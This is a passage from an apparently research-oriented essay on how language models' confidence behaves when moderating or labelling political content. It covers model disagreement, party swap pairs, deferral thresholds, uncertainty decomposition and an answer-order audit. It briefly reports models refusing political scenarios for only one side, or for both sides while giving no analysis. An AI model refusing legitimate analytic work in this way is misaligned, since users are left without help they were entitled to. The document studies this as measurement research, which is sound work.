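If nine of 13 models always take the ballot post down and four always leave it up, the total is 0.43, and all of it comes from differences between models. Running any one of them a hundred times will give the same answer every time. If all 13 models instead take the post down with a probability of 9/13, or about 69%, the total is still 0.43, but all of it is variation within models, and a few runs of any one of them would probably reveal it. In the coding study, Gemma 3 27B behaved more like a model in the first example, while GPT-OSS was closer to the second on the texts where its labels changed.

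Stated confidence doesn't appear in the formula. A model can state 0.9 whether it would answer "take down" in every run or in seven runs out of ten. A separate test is needed to show whether stated confidence falls on contested cases. None of these studies compared it with sampling spread and disagreement between models on the same texts.

Disagreement between models currently has the best support as a way to find contested posts, and a model's stated confidence has the weakest. Models disagreed more on texts that split the three coders, and their disagreement also identified texts that divided experts and online workers. Running one model repeatedly is cheaper, but it worked clearly for only three of the seven models tested, so a platform should first try it on posts that several moderators have judged.

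A panel of models can still agree when a case is unclear. In the media-bias study, GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, but models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.26 to 0.51. Part of that gap is expected because individual human ratings are noisy. But if all 13 models read the ballot post as an accusation, the Gini impurity would be zero and the post would look clear, even though it divided the moderators.

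## Confidence on political texts and questions

The ballot post is both contested and political. If a model is less sure about it than about a post giving a polling station's opening hours, the reason could be its insinuation, its election topic or both. Political posts are often more ambiguous than others, so a simple comparison with neutral posts can't show whether politics itself affects confidence.

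Suppose a model's average confidence is 0.9 on clear posts and 0.7 on contested ones, whatever the subject. If 60% of the political posts and 20% of the neutral posts are contested, its average confidence is 0.78 on political posts and 0.86 on neutral ones. The gap of 0.08 comes entirely from the different shares of contested posts, though it could be mistaken for an effect of politics. The mixture can also hide a real effect if politics makes the model too confident, because that can cancel the lower confidence on contested posts.

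Two experimental designs avoid this problem. Matching on human split compares political and neutral posts that people disagree about to the same degree, which tests whether a political subject changes the model's confidence. Swap pairs change only the party or country named in a post, which tests whether confidence depends on which one is named. A model that is equally unsure about posts on both parties will pass a swap test even if it is much surer about posts on restaurants.

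### Matching on human split

A neutral counterpart to the ballot post could be a comment about a restaurant: "Another forty five-star reviews overnight. Funny how they always turn up." Under a rule against unsupported accusations of fraud, moderators must again decide whether an insinuation counts as a claim. The comment matches the ballot post if four out of ten moderators would remove it.

The match has to be on the share of moderators who chose one fixed label. A post that four out of ten would take down has the same amount of disagreement as one that six would take down, but the signed scores should differ. After sorting the posts into groups with similar shares, one compares political and neutral posts within each group $h$ and averages the differences:

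$$D = \sum_h w_h\left(\bar{s}_{h}^{\,\text{political}} - \bar{s}_{h}^{\,\text{neutral}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean signed score, and the weights $w_h$ add up to 1. When "take down" is the reference answer, a positive $D$ means the model scores political posts further toward removal than neutral posts that moderators judged the same way. The same formula works for the within-item spread and the deferral rate. All three measures are necessary because a model can have the same mean score on both kinds of post but be less steady on one.

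Matching works poorly with few moderators. Suppose half of the political posts and a tenth of the neutral ones would split moderators 80 to 20, and all moderators would agree on the rest. Three moderators would agree on an 80–20 post 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Among posts with a unanimous vote, 34% of the political ones would therefore be 80–20 posts, compared with 5% of the neutral ones. With ten moderators, these shares fall to 10% and 1%.

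The panel's politics matter too, because if moderators split along party lines, a panel drawn mostly from one party will agree on posts that would divide a balanced one. Matching posts on length also makes sense, because length was the only text feature that predicted disagreement among the coders in the study by Nakamura and colleagues.

### Political swap pairs

The ballot post becomes a swap pair when one version has "Another 4,000 ballots for Party A" and the other has "for Party B". Moderators should still check both versions. If late ballots in that county usually favour Party A, the two insinuations are not equally plausible, and a difference in confidence might be justified.

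The mean difference between the two signed scores shows whether the model leans toward removing posts about one party. It can be zero even if the party name matters, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out across pairs. The average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, detects such shifts, but random variation also makes it larger than zero. As before, chance alone makes two single readings differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, and averaging $K$ readings of each version divides this by $\sqrt{K}$. With the ballot post's standard deviation of 0.042 and five readings per version, the average difference due to chance is about 0.02. An experiment therefore needs control pairs, such as two fictional parties or two neutral wordings, to show how large an ordinary difference is.

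In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the aggressor and the target. Half of their 32 country pairs were in active conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, either real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, or fictional ones. Seven open-weight models classified each act, rated its severity and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored every pair of responses from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and responsibility.

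All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. But responses also differed a lot when only the opening sentence of the prompt changed. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that baseline for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls. Without controls, the whole difference would have seemed political, although only about 0.67 points go beyond what any swap of names produces. In two Qwen models, developed in China, pairs involving China scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher than the other pairs in conflict or tension. In the other models, that difference was at most 0.55.

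The experiment did not measure the models' confidence, only their answers. Its scoring counts a stated violation for one country and a hedged answer for the other as a moderate inconsistency, so some of the unequal treatment may be a difference in expressed certainty. The published averages don't separate this from other differences. Most responses came from a single run at temperature 0, so the study can't show whether the models were also less steady on some countries.

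### Equal averages, unequal deferral

In an invented example, a model reads 100 swap pairs and answers "take down" every time. The system acts without human review when the model's confidence score is 0.8 or higher.

| Signed score for "take down" | Posts naming Party A | Posts naming Party B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 45 |
| **Mean score** | **0.85** | **0.85** |
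| **Sent to a reviewer** | **20%** | **45%** |

The system removes 80 posts about Party A without review but only 55 about Party B. An audit of average confidence would miss this difference because the average is the same for both parties. Which party benefits depends on what the reviewers do with the posts they receive.

The test for a difference uses only the pairs in which one version went to a reviewer and the other did not. Suppose the system deferred both versions of 10 pairs, only the Party A version of another 10, and only the Party B version of 35. If the party made no difference, the last two numbers should be about equal. A split as uneven as 35 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

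Variation between runs can have the same effect. Suppose every post has a true mean of 0.85, but the standard deviation between runs is 0.03 for Party A and 0.10 for Party B. If the readings are normally distributed, they fall below 0.8 about 5% of the time for Party A and 31% of the time for Party B. Averaging several readings of each post would shrink this gap, but it would not shrink the gap in the table if those scores are the same on every run.

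### Confidence in labelling political texts

Studies of real political texts have mostly tested whether confidence predicts errors, without comparing political and neutral cases. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested whether agreement among repeated answers could be used to find edge cases. GPT-4 redid 27 labelling tasks from published social science research, many of them about politics, labelling each text at least five times at a temperature of 0.7. About 85% of the labels were the same in every run, and accuracy on those was 19.4% higher than on the rest.

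If GPT-4's average accuracy of 86% over the 27 tasks also applies to the repeated runs, roughly 70% of all errors were in labels that never changed. People reviewing only the inconsistent labels would have missed those errors. Accuracy also varied between tasks, even on the same texts. On one collection of political speeches, the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are right, was 0.26 for one task and 0.81 for another.

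GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Newer coding experiments by Nakamura and colleagues suggest that how well the method works depends on the model, since some models almost never changed their label, even on texts the coders disagreed on.

Stated confidence can also help separate the political texts a model classifies well from those it classifies poorly. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) had GPT-4o guess people's political alignment from what they wrote online. The average F1 score was about 0.5 for the texts where it was least confident and above 0.8 where it was most confident. But a person's alignment is a fact researchers can look up, so the result doesn't show that confidence would fall on a post whose meaning people disagree about.

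Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, used stated confidence to choose which texts people should label. GPT-4o sorted 2,000 news texts into left-leaning, centre and right-leaning, and stated its confidence in each label. The aim was to estimate the share of texts with a given leaning from a limited number of human labels:

$$\text{estimated share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\lambda m_i + \frac{r_i}{q_i}\,(h_i - \lambda m_i)\right]$$

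Here $n$ is the number of texts. For text $i$, $m_i$ is the model's label and $h_i$ is the human label, where 1 means the text has the leaning and 0 means it does not. $q_i$ is the chance of sending the text to a person, which is higher when the stated confidence suggests an error, and $r_i$ is 1 if a person labels it and 0 otherwise. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Dividing by $q_i$ lets each checked text stand in for similar ones that nobody checked. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the model's labels are biased, as long as every text has some chance of human review.

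With 500 human labels, this method was as precise as using 650 human labels alone for left-leaning texts and about 820 for right-leaning ones, gains of 30% and 64%. Combining the model's labels with a random sample of human labels gave gains of 21% and 61%, so stated confidence added little. The difference could be due to chance, or to the random-sample version using a fixed $\lambda$ of 1. But on headlines about global warming, the gain was 103% with stated confidence and 14% without it.

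Gligorić and colleagues used only the model's labels to calculate intervals that should contain the share found by human annotators in 90% of trials. The intervals met that target for right-leaning texts, but for left-leaning texts they contained the share in only 2% of trials. A single accuracy figure for all the texts would have hidden this difference.

*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among models with agreement among people. The study used 22 models and 23,228 arguments from *Question Time*, a British political debate programme. Each model read every argument five times and either placed it on a scale from left to right or marked it as not political. The researchers then chose 800 arguments on which a group of 12 models almost unanimously agreed about whether the argument was political, and 200 on which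 those models were about evenly split. Three online workers judged each of these 1,000 arguments.

| Agreement (Krippendorff's α) | Models nearly unanimous | Models divided |
|---|---|---|
| Among people | 0.317 | 0.259 |
| Among the models | 0.578 | −0.048 |

The human workers agreed slightly less on the arguments that divided the models. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as evidence of real ambiguity, but the difference is small compared with the workers' general lack of agreement. The difference in agreement was much larger among the models, mostly because of how the researchers chose the arguments. If 22 models split in the same proportion on every argument, α is about −1/21, or −0.048, which matches the published value.

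The models were not always right even when they nearly all agreed. On those 800 arguments, their combined answer matched the majority of the three workers 71% of the time. The workers were probably wrong in some of the mismatches, but a platform that treated agreement among the models as proof of a clear case could not have told which ones.

In the study closest to the ballot post, *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) collected tweets about women in the UK Parliament and had five small open models label them as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. Anti-sexist tweets often repeat the language they criticise, and the models frequently labelled them as sexist. Dutta and Banducci warn that moderation could silence people who object to abuse.

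The study measured confidence by perplexity, which is 1 when a model gives every token it writes a probability of 1. The inverse of perplexity is a kind of average token probability. Three annotators had labelled 510 of the tweets. With a basic prompt, Mistral's average token probability was 0.80 on tweets that divided the annotators and 0.81 on the others. Llama's was 0.75 and 0.73, so it was slightly more confident on the disputed tweets. The study says in one place that perplexity rises with human disagreement and in another that it stays the same. The figures support the second claim for most of the models. The models were, however, less confident on tweets they labelled inconsistently. Llama's average was 0.66 on tweets where its label varied and 0.77 where it didn't.

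Two other features of the study make it weaker evidence of overconfidence. Dutta and Banducci report an entropy of about 5.00 for almost every label and prompt, and interpret this as uniform confidence. But a choice between three labels cannot have an entropy above 1.58 bits, so the figure must measure something else. They also gave each disputed tweet the label that received the fewest votes, to preserve minority views, so a model that agreed with two annotators out of three was counted as wrong.

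### Answers to political and value questions

Research on political opinions in language models has mostly studied the models' answers. Earlier work by Röttger and colleagues showed that the phrase introducing a question changes how models respond to the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 89 statements from the quiz and the World Values Survey, an established academic questionnaire. The study used each statement in its original form, as a paraphrase and in a version expressing the opposite view. It combined these three versions with ten ways of asking for a response, which made 30 prompts per statement. Running each prompt three times on each of 11 models produced 88,110 responses.

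Rewording a request could reverse a model's apparent politics. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without chat training leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when told "please respond". Models trained to follow instructions were steadier, apart from GPT-3.5. Requiring a number from 1 to 5 instead of a free answer caused much larger shifts, in no consistent direction. These models are all old by current standards, and the finding that still matters is that a forced choice can produce a different answer from an open question.

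To score each model, Faulborn and colleagues subtracted its rate of disagreement from its rate of agreement, separately for right-wing statements ($R$) and left-wing ones ($L$):

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{(A_R - D_R) - (A_L - D_L)}{2}$$

$A$ and $D$ are the shares of responses that agree and disagree. A score of −1 is fully left-wing and 1 is fully right-wing. A score of 0 could come from a model that stays neutral, agrees with everything, or takes a different side on each run. Average bias therefore can't show whether a model's answers are steady.

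More recent models are still inconsistent across prompting methods. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used politicians' social media posts to compare three ways of finding a model's stance, which often gave conflicting results. Larger models were no more consistent, except in the DeepSeek family. Two annotators then examined 30 cases of disagreement and found 22 weak or qualified responses and three labels that the judging model had got wrong. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from forcing cautious answers into categories, since a shift from "slightly in favour" to "neutral" changes the label even if the stance has hardly moved.

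A signed score would show the size of the shift. Suppose a model agrees, with a confidence of 0.8, that platforms should remove insinuations about elections. In a new conversation, it agrees, with a confidence of 0.7, that platforms should leave them up. On a scale where 1 means removal and 0 means leaving them up, its scores are 0.8 and 0.3. This is a question of values, so neither score is right or wrong, but the difference of 0.5 shows that the wording has a large effect on the answer.

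OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias in late 2025. According to Abboud and colleagues, the evaluations use models to judge responses for even-handedness, treatment of opposing views, and refusals. Anthropic's compares answers to paired prompts. By this description, both measure a model's answers but not its confidence. Abboud and colleagues also cite audits that found different answers in different languages, including assertive accounts close to official state positions. Their own experiment used only English, so it can't show whether a model that is even-handed in English is also even-handed in other languages.

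### Refusals and hedges

Models sometimes refuse political questions or answer without taking a clear side. An experiment on confidence then has no reading for those questions, and leaving them out can change the result. Suppose a model judges 100 posts about Party A, with a confidence of 0.9 on 70 of them and 0.6 on the other 30, which are contested. On matching posts about Party B, its confidence is again 0.9 on the first 70, but it refuses to judge the 30 contested ones. With the refusals left out, average confidence is 0.81 for Party A and 0.90 for Party B. The model looks more confident about Party B only because that average excludes the contested posts.

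Leaving out refusals also makes the deferral rate wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, the system sends 30% of the posts about Party A to a reviewer, while the rate for Party B appears to be zero. If refusals also go to reviewers, as they probably should, the rate for Party B is 30% too. A researcher should report the refusal rate for each side and count refusals according to what the working system does with them. For mean confidence, a range is safer than a single average. If the 30 missing confidences could be anything from 0 to 1, the true mean for Party B lies between 0.63 and 0.93.

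One-sided refusals had a large effect on the unequal-treatment scores in the experiment by Abboud and colleagues. The smaller of the two Qwen models rejected the scenario as false or implausible for only one of the two countries in 22% of the pairs in conflict or tension. Its score was 4.96 with all responses, 3.56 without refusals and 3.27 without rejected scenarios, so dropping these cases would have hidden about a third of the measured difference. The larger GPT-OSS model had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario, which is even-handed but gives the user no analysis.

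Hedged answers raise a similar problem, because the result depends on how one classifies them. Suppose 40 out of 100 responses agree with a statement, 10 disagree and 50 discuss both sides. If the 50 count as neutral, the share agreeing minus the share disagreeing is 0.3. If they count as unrelated to the question, Faulborn and colleagues' method leaves them out of the total, and the difference rises to 0.6.

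They also excluded about a third of all responses because their automatic stance classifier was less than 90% confident about them. This made the remaining labels more accurate, but the excluded responses were probably more hedged than the rest. If 60% of the remaining responses agree with a statement, the share among all responses could be anywhere from 40% to 73%. Responses that are hard to classify matter most in an experiment on ambiguity, so a person should read at least a sample of them.

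### Changes between model versions

A provider can replace a model while the moderation rules and the threshold stay the same, but there is little evidence on how this affects confidence on social issues. Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 of their tasks with GPT-4 in April and November 2023. They found no meaningful change, with average accuracy rising by 0.007 and the F1 score by 0.022. However, the comparison did not track confidence and covered only one model over seven months. Stable averages can also hide changes on single posts.

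Later training can change a model's political answers. In all three families of open models that Faulborn and colleagues tested, the versions trained to follow instructions were further left than those without that training. Two releases of a chatbot usually differ less than these versions do, but a provider that revises this stage of training could shift the model's judgments on social issues without changing the model's name.

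The safest way to detect drift is to keep a fixed set of political and neutral posts and run them through both versions. The change that is specific to politics is

$$\left(\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{\text{old}}\right)_{\text{political}} - \left(\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{\text{old}}\right)_{\text{neutral}}$$

For example, if the average score for "take down" rises from 0.50 to 0.58 on political posts and from 0.50 to 0.53 on neutral ones, the political posts rose by 0.05 more than the neutral ones. A lower threshold or a general recalibration would not remove this difference. The comparison should also include deferral rates and swap pairs, because the average can stay the same when scores rise for posts about one party and fall for posts about the other.

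People's judgments change too. A phrase can become a slur or a political slogan within months, and a model that follows the new meaning has improved. Moderators therefore need to rejudge the fixed set periodically. Changing only the dates in a text can also affect a model's judgment. When Abboud and colleagues moved their scenarios to earlier years, some models treated the two countries less evenly, mainly because they rejected more scenarios for only one side. A model might similarly reject a true post about an election that took place after its training.

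### The missing experiment

To separate the effect of politics on a model's confidence from the effect of ambiguity, a study needs both political and neutral posts, several human judgments of each post, and repeated measurements of that confidence. None of these studies has all three.

| Study | What it recorded | Repeated readings | Several human judgments per case | Control for politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
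| Pangakis and Wolken | Labels | At least 5 runs | On some tasks, but not used as a split | None |
| Gligorić and colleagues | Labels and stated confidence | None | Not used | None |
| Robinson and colleagues | Labels and positions | 5 runs | 3 | None |
| Dutta and Banducci | Labels and token probabilities | Several samples and 4 prompts | 3, on 510 tweets | None |
| Faulborn and colleagues | Answers | 3 runs of 30 prompts | None | None |
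| Abboud and colleagues | Answers | Usually 1 run | None | Swap pairs and controls |

A suitable experiment would have four groups of posts: clear political, contested political, clear neutral and contested neutral. Each political post would also have a version naming the other side. At least ten trained moderators, with a balance of political views, would judge every post under the same rule. Researchers would run every version through the model five times under each of three wordings, starting a new conversation each time, and record its answer, stated confidence and any refusal.

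Each group needs about 290 posts to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between deferral rates of 20% and 30%. Four groups would require about 11,600 human judgments, not counting checks on the swapped versions. The model would need 17,400 readings for the original posts and 8,700 for the swapped ones. The human judgments are likely to cost more than the readings, but they can be reused for every later model as long as the moderators recheck them when the rule or the language changes.

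## What steady and unsteady confidence each indicate

That experiment would give every post an average confidence and a within-item spread, but it wouldn't show what caused either number. If the model gives the ballot post 0.95 on every reading, it may be able to classify that post reliably, or it may give 0.95 to everything. Finding the cause requires another test whose result would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

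In the results, confidence is steady and high, steady and middling, steady and low, or unsteady. With two labels, middling means a stated confidence near 0.5, and low means well below 0.5. Unsteady means that the signed score varies, so reversed answers count as unsteadiness.

### Steady and high

Suppose the model answers "take down" with a confidence of 0.95 every time. The platform hopes this is because the post breaks the rule and the model has detected the violation. The easiest alternative to rule out is that the model habitually reports 0.95, whatever its answer. The platform can test for this by reversing the question and checking whether "leave up" also gets 0.95.

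A shared error, a mistake the model repeats on every run, can pass that check. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on factual questions. They recorded each model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as a shared error if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested how well several methods separated wrong answers from right ones in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One method, semantic entropy, measures the spread of sampled answers across meanings. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on shared errors, which is about chance level or worse.

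Much of that collapse follows from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected shared errors for their identical answers, and semantic entropy treats identical answers as certain. But P(True), which doesn't rely on repeated answers, also did worse on shared errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on the other errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than small ones did, but about as many shared errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing proportion of their remaining errors.

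A second model is a better test. On the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a shared error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The two models come from different developers and Llama is five times larger, so more similar models would probably make the same errors more often.

The second-model test is weaker on contested text because models can agree on a text that people disagree about, as the political coding experiments showed. Only a human panel can reveal that disagreement.

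### Steady and middling

A steady 0.5 may be right. The ideal predictor that Baan and colleagues constructed would give 0.5 to any post that splits people evenly. But a model might also give 0.5 because it has no information about what the county found, or because the rule doesn't settle whether insinuations count. It might also give middling scores to every post about elections.

Adding context to a question tests whether it was missing information. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make clear medical questions vague by removing clinical details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. Models answered the vague versions less accurately. The researchers then built a system that detects vague questions from the model's internal state and asks for clarification before answering. It raised average accuracy across four open models by 9.48% over the baselines.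 The paper defines the uncertainty caused by vague questions as irreducible, although asking a follow-up question reduced it.

For the ballot post, the added context could be the county's records or the rest of the thread. If that context moves the score from 0.5 to near 0 or 1, missing information explains the uncertainty. The test also needs an irrelevant passage of similar length as a control, because even neutral text can change an answer.

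If adding context doesn't change the score, reviewers can try changing the rule. If a gap in the rule caused the doubt, adding a sentence that states whether insinuations count should move the score, much as the rewritten codebook brought the political coders closer to agreement. If the score stays at 0.5 and moderators who apply the same rule split evenly, 0.5 is an accurate score for the case. A model that hedges out of habit, however, also gives 0.5 to clear posts, such as one listing a polling station's opening hours, because it is reacting to the topic.

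### Steady and low

With two labels, steady confidence below 50% contradicts the answer. A model that replies "take down, 20%" implies an 80% chance that "leave up" is right, so it should have given that answer. The 20% may measure something else, such as how serious the violation is, or neither label may fit and the prompt forced a choice. Asking for a probability for each label, with "cannot tell" as an added option, can distinguish these explanations. If the model gives 70% to "cannot tell", the forced choice was the problem. If it gives 90% to "take down", it probably misunderstood the original scale.

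When there are many labels, a model can coherently have low confidence in all of them. For example, a model sorting a post into one of ten topics may give none of them more than 0.3. Adding context can then show whether the model lacks knowledge, and a human panel can judge whether the post belongs to several topics.

### Unsteady

Scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 could come from two different wordings of the prompt. Repeating each wording tests for this. If wording is the cause, the scores will be steady within each wording and differ between the two. The model could also lack the facts and guess differently each time, in which case adding relevant context should reduce the spread.

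If the text is ambiguous, the model may be alternating between two readings. One can test this by stating the reading in the prompt, first treating "funny how they always turn up" as an accusation and then as a grumble. Scores that are steadily high for the accusation and steadily low for the grumble point to ambiguity. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) presents a general version of this test. The method generates several clarifications of an input, adds each one to the input separately, and measures how much the model's answers differ.

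According to *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), comparing answers can make a clear input look ambiguous, because two clarifications with the same meaning can lead to different answers. It can also hide ambiguity, because two clarifications with different meanings can lead to the same answer. The study therefore compares only the clarifications. This method detected ambiguity better and used far fewer output tokens. For moderation, however, hidden ambiguity is often harmless. If a post breaks the rule whether its author meant it as an accusation or a cruel joke, the platform doesn't need to know which it was.

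### Tests that separate the explanations

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and high | Knowledge | Second model and outside evidence | Both support the answer |
| | Shared error | Second model and outside evidence | The second model disagrees and the evidence supports it |
| | Habitual number | Reversed question | The two confidences don't add up to about 1 |
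| | Contested case | Human panel | People split, though the model doesn't |
| Steady and middling | Missing facts | Relevant context | The score moves toward 0 or 1 |
| | Underspecified rule | Clearer rule | The score moves and people agree more |
| | Contested case | Human panel with the clearer rule | People still split |
| | Habitual hedging | Clear posts on the same topic | The score is still near 0.5 |
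| Steady and low | Misunderstood scale | Probability for each label | The new numbers support the original answer |
| | No suitable label | "Cannot tell" as an option | The model prefers it |
| Unsteady | Sensitivity to wording | Repeated runs of each wording | Scores differ between wordings but not within them |
| | Ambiguous text | Each reading stated in turn | Scores differ between readings but not within them |
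| | Underspecified rule | Clearer rule | The spread shrinks |
| | Missing facts | Relevant context | The spread shrinks |

Several explanations can be true of the same post. The rule doesn't mention hints like the ballot post, and the model may also know nothing about the count the post refers to, so a clearer rule may remove only part of the spread. The tests are too expensive to run on every post, so it makes sense to run them on a sample from each pattern.

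### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A model that always gives 0.5 and one that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average. To separate them, let $p_k$ be the signed score on reading $k$ and $\bar{p}$ the average over $K$ readings. A yes/no outcome with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. The variance at the average score then splits into two parts:

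$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{within readings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{between readings}}$$

To see why, let $\overline{p^2}$ be the average of the squared scores. The within-reading part is $\bar{p} - \overline{p^2}$ and the between-reading part is $\overline{p^2} - \bar{p}^2$. Their sum is $\bar{p} - \bar{p}^2$, or $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, because the $\overline{p^2}$ terms cancel. The variance divides by $K$ rather than $K-1$ so that the parts add up exactly. Apart from a factor of 2, this is the formula that earlier separated variation within models from differences between them.

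Both models have a total of 0.25, but it divides differently:

| Four readings | Within readings | Between readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Researchers often treat the between-reading part as epistemic, meaning that it reflects the model's own lack of knowledge. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, justify this with squared error. If each score is a candidate for the true probability of "yes" and we don't know which is right, the best forecast is their average, and its expected squared error is the sum of the between-reading and within-reading parts. Learning the true probability would reduce that expected error by exactly the between-reading part. The within-reading part would remain, because even the true probability leaves the outcome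 uncertain. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) traces this use of the formula to a 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues.

The argument works if any of the readings could be the true one. In their experiments on standard image sets, Sale and colleagues used five separately trained neural networks. Where such networks disagree, the training did not settle the answer, and more data might. When one language model is given ten wordings of a prompt, all ten answers come from the same training. Differences among them show how the model responds to wording, which may have little to do with what it learned in training.

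*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out another assumption, that the prediction of the model in use equals the average over the candidates. This assumption can be badly wrong when the candidates are different wordings of a prompt. If a platform's own prompt gives the ballot post 0.9 while other wordings bring the average down to 0.5, the total of 0.25 describes the combined wordings rather than the prompt the platform uses.

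Wording effects could arguably still count as the model's own uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the gap between a model and the same model with a perfect prompt, so a bad prompt adds to it. But the spread across wordings doesn't measure that gap. If a perfect prompt would give 0.4 and all ten tested wordings give 0.95, the gap is large and the between-reading part is zero.

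### What the between-reading part measures

Ambiguous text causes a bigger problem. *Input Clarification Ensembling* uses a similar split, based on entropy instead of variance, but its readings come from different clarifications of the input. It therefore attributes the between-reading part to the case (aleatoric uncertainty) and mostly attributes the rest to the model, which is the opposite of the usual interpretation. The formula alone doesn't determine which interpretation is correct, because it doesn't specify what changed between readings.

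Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, deal with this by varying both the interpretation of the input and the model. With squared error as the loss, their split becomes

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\text{avg}\,[p(1-p)]}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\text{avg}_m\,[\text{Var}_z(p)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_m[\text{avg}_z(p)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

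$z$ is the interpretation, $m$ is the model, and "avg" without a subscript is the average over all readings. In the table, two models score the ballot post under each of two stated interpretations. Both examples use the same four scores, arranged differently.

| | Read as an accusation | Read as a grumble |
|---|---|---|
| **Example A:** model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Example A:** model 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
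| **Example B:** model 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Example B:** model 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The residual part is 0.09 in both examples. In example A, the remaining 0.16 is all specification uncertainty, and finding out what the post means would remove it. In example B, the 0.16 is all epistemic uncertainty, and the platform needs a better model to reduce it. Neither remedy reduces the residual part, so the platform can avoid that risk only by leaving the case undecided.

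The specification part of uncertainty was the best at detecting missing information in questions. On 1,000 pairs of an intact question and a damaged version, its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.79, while the epistemic part was near chance at 0.52 to 0.53. Total uncertainty without clarifications also did well, at 0.73 to 0.78. On ordinary questions, some of them ambiguous, total uncertainty fell to chance and the specification part fell to between 0.60 and 0.67. Clarifications therefore helped most with natural ambiguity, but much of it still went undetected.

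The method assumes that the user had one intent and could reveal it. The person who wrote the ballot post may have wanted to leave its meaning open, and a moderation rule may depend on what readers infer. A panel would then have to decide which interpretation counts.

### An audit of answer order

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tests how confidence relates to both instability and bias. The audit covered 1,638,000 decisions from twelve decision models, one of them in two settings. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Developers market them for tasks like content moderation, where software acts on the answer without human review.

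Most of the test items came from BBQ, a set of about 58,500 questions on social stereotypes. Each question gives a short context and three options: two people or groups, and an answer such as "can't be determined". The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the first two options the second time. The share of answers that flipped ranged from zero for a model called Von, which is designed to ignore option order, to 73% on one topic for Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small general-purpose model.

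Repeating the same requests would not have revealed most of this unsteadiness. Tev1-0.8B, a decision model built on the same small Qwen model, changed 41% to 60% of its answers, depending on the topic, when the researchers reordered the options. It changed none when they reran the same requests in a different sequence.

A second test showed two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical. Qwen3.5 9B answered "yes" to almost every pair in both orders, so it picked the stereotypical sentence nearly always when it came first and almost never when it came second. These results average to 0.50, which looks like complete indecision. For a typical pair, though, the scores are 1 and 0, so the entire uncertainty of 0.25 lies between readings. This uncertainty reflects a habit of answering "yes", not ambiguity or a gap in knowledge.

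Eight of the thirteen configurations report a confidence. In 79 of the 82 combinations of model and dataset with at least one flip, average confidence was lower on the items that flipped than on those that didn't. The median gap was 0.19. For example, a commercial model called Jev switched between "can't be determined" and "the physician" on one item, with confidences of 0.43 and 0.34. On another, it chose "the physician" both times, with confidences of 0.94 and 0.92.

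Bias did not follow this rule. BBQ's bias score is positive when a model's errors follow the stereotype. The table shows how often this score was higher among answers with confidence above 0.7 than among those with confidence below 0.5.

| Model | Lower confidence on flipped items | Higher bias score among confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash | 12 of 12 datasets | 11 of 11 topics |
| Clef | 11 of 12 | 9 of 11 |
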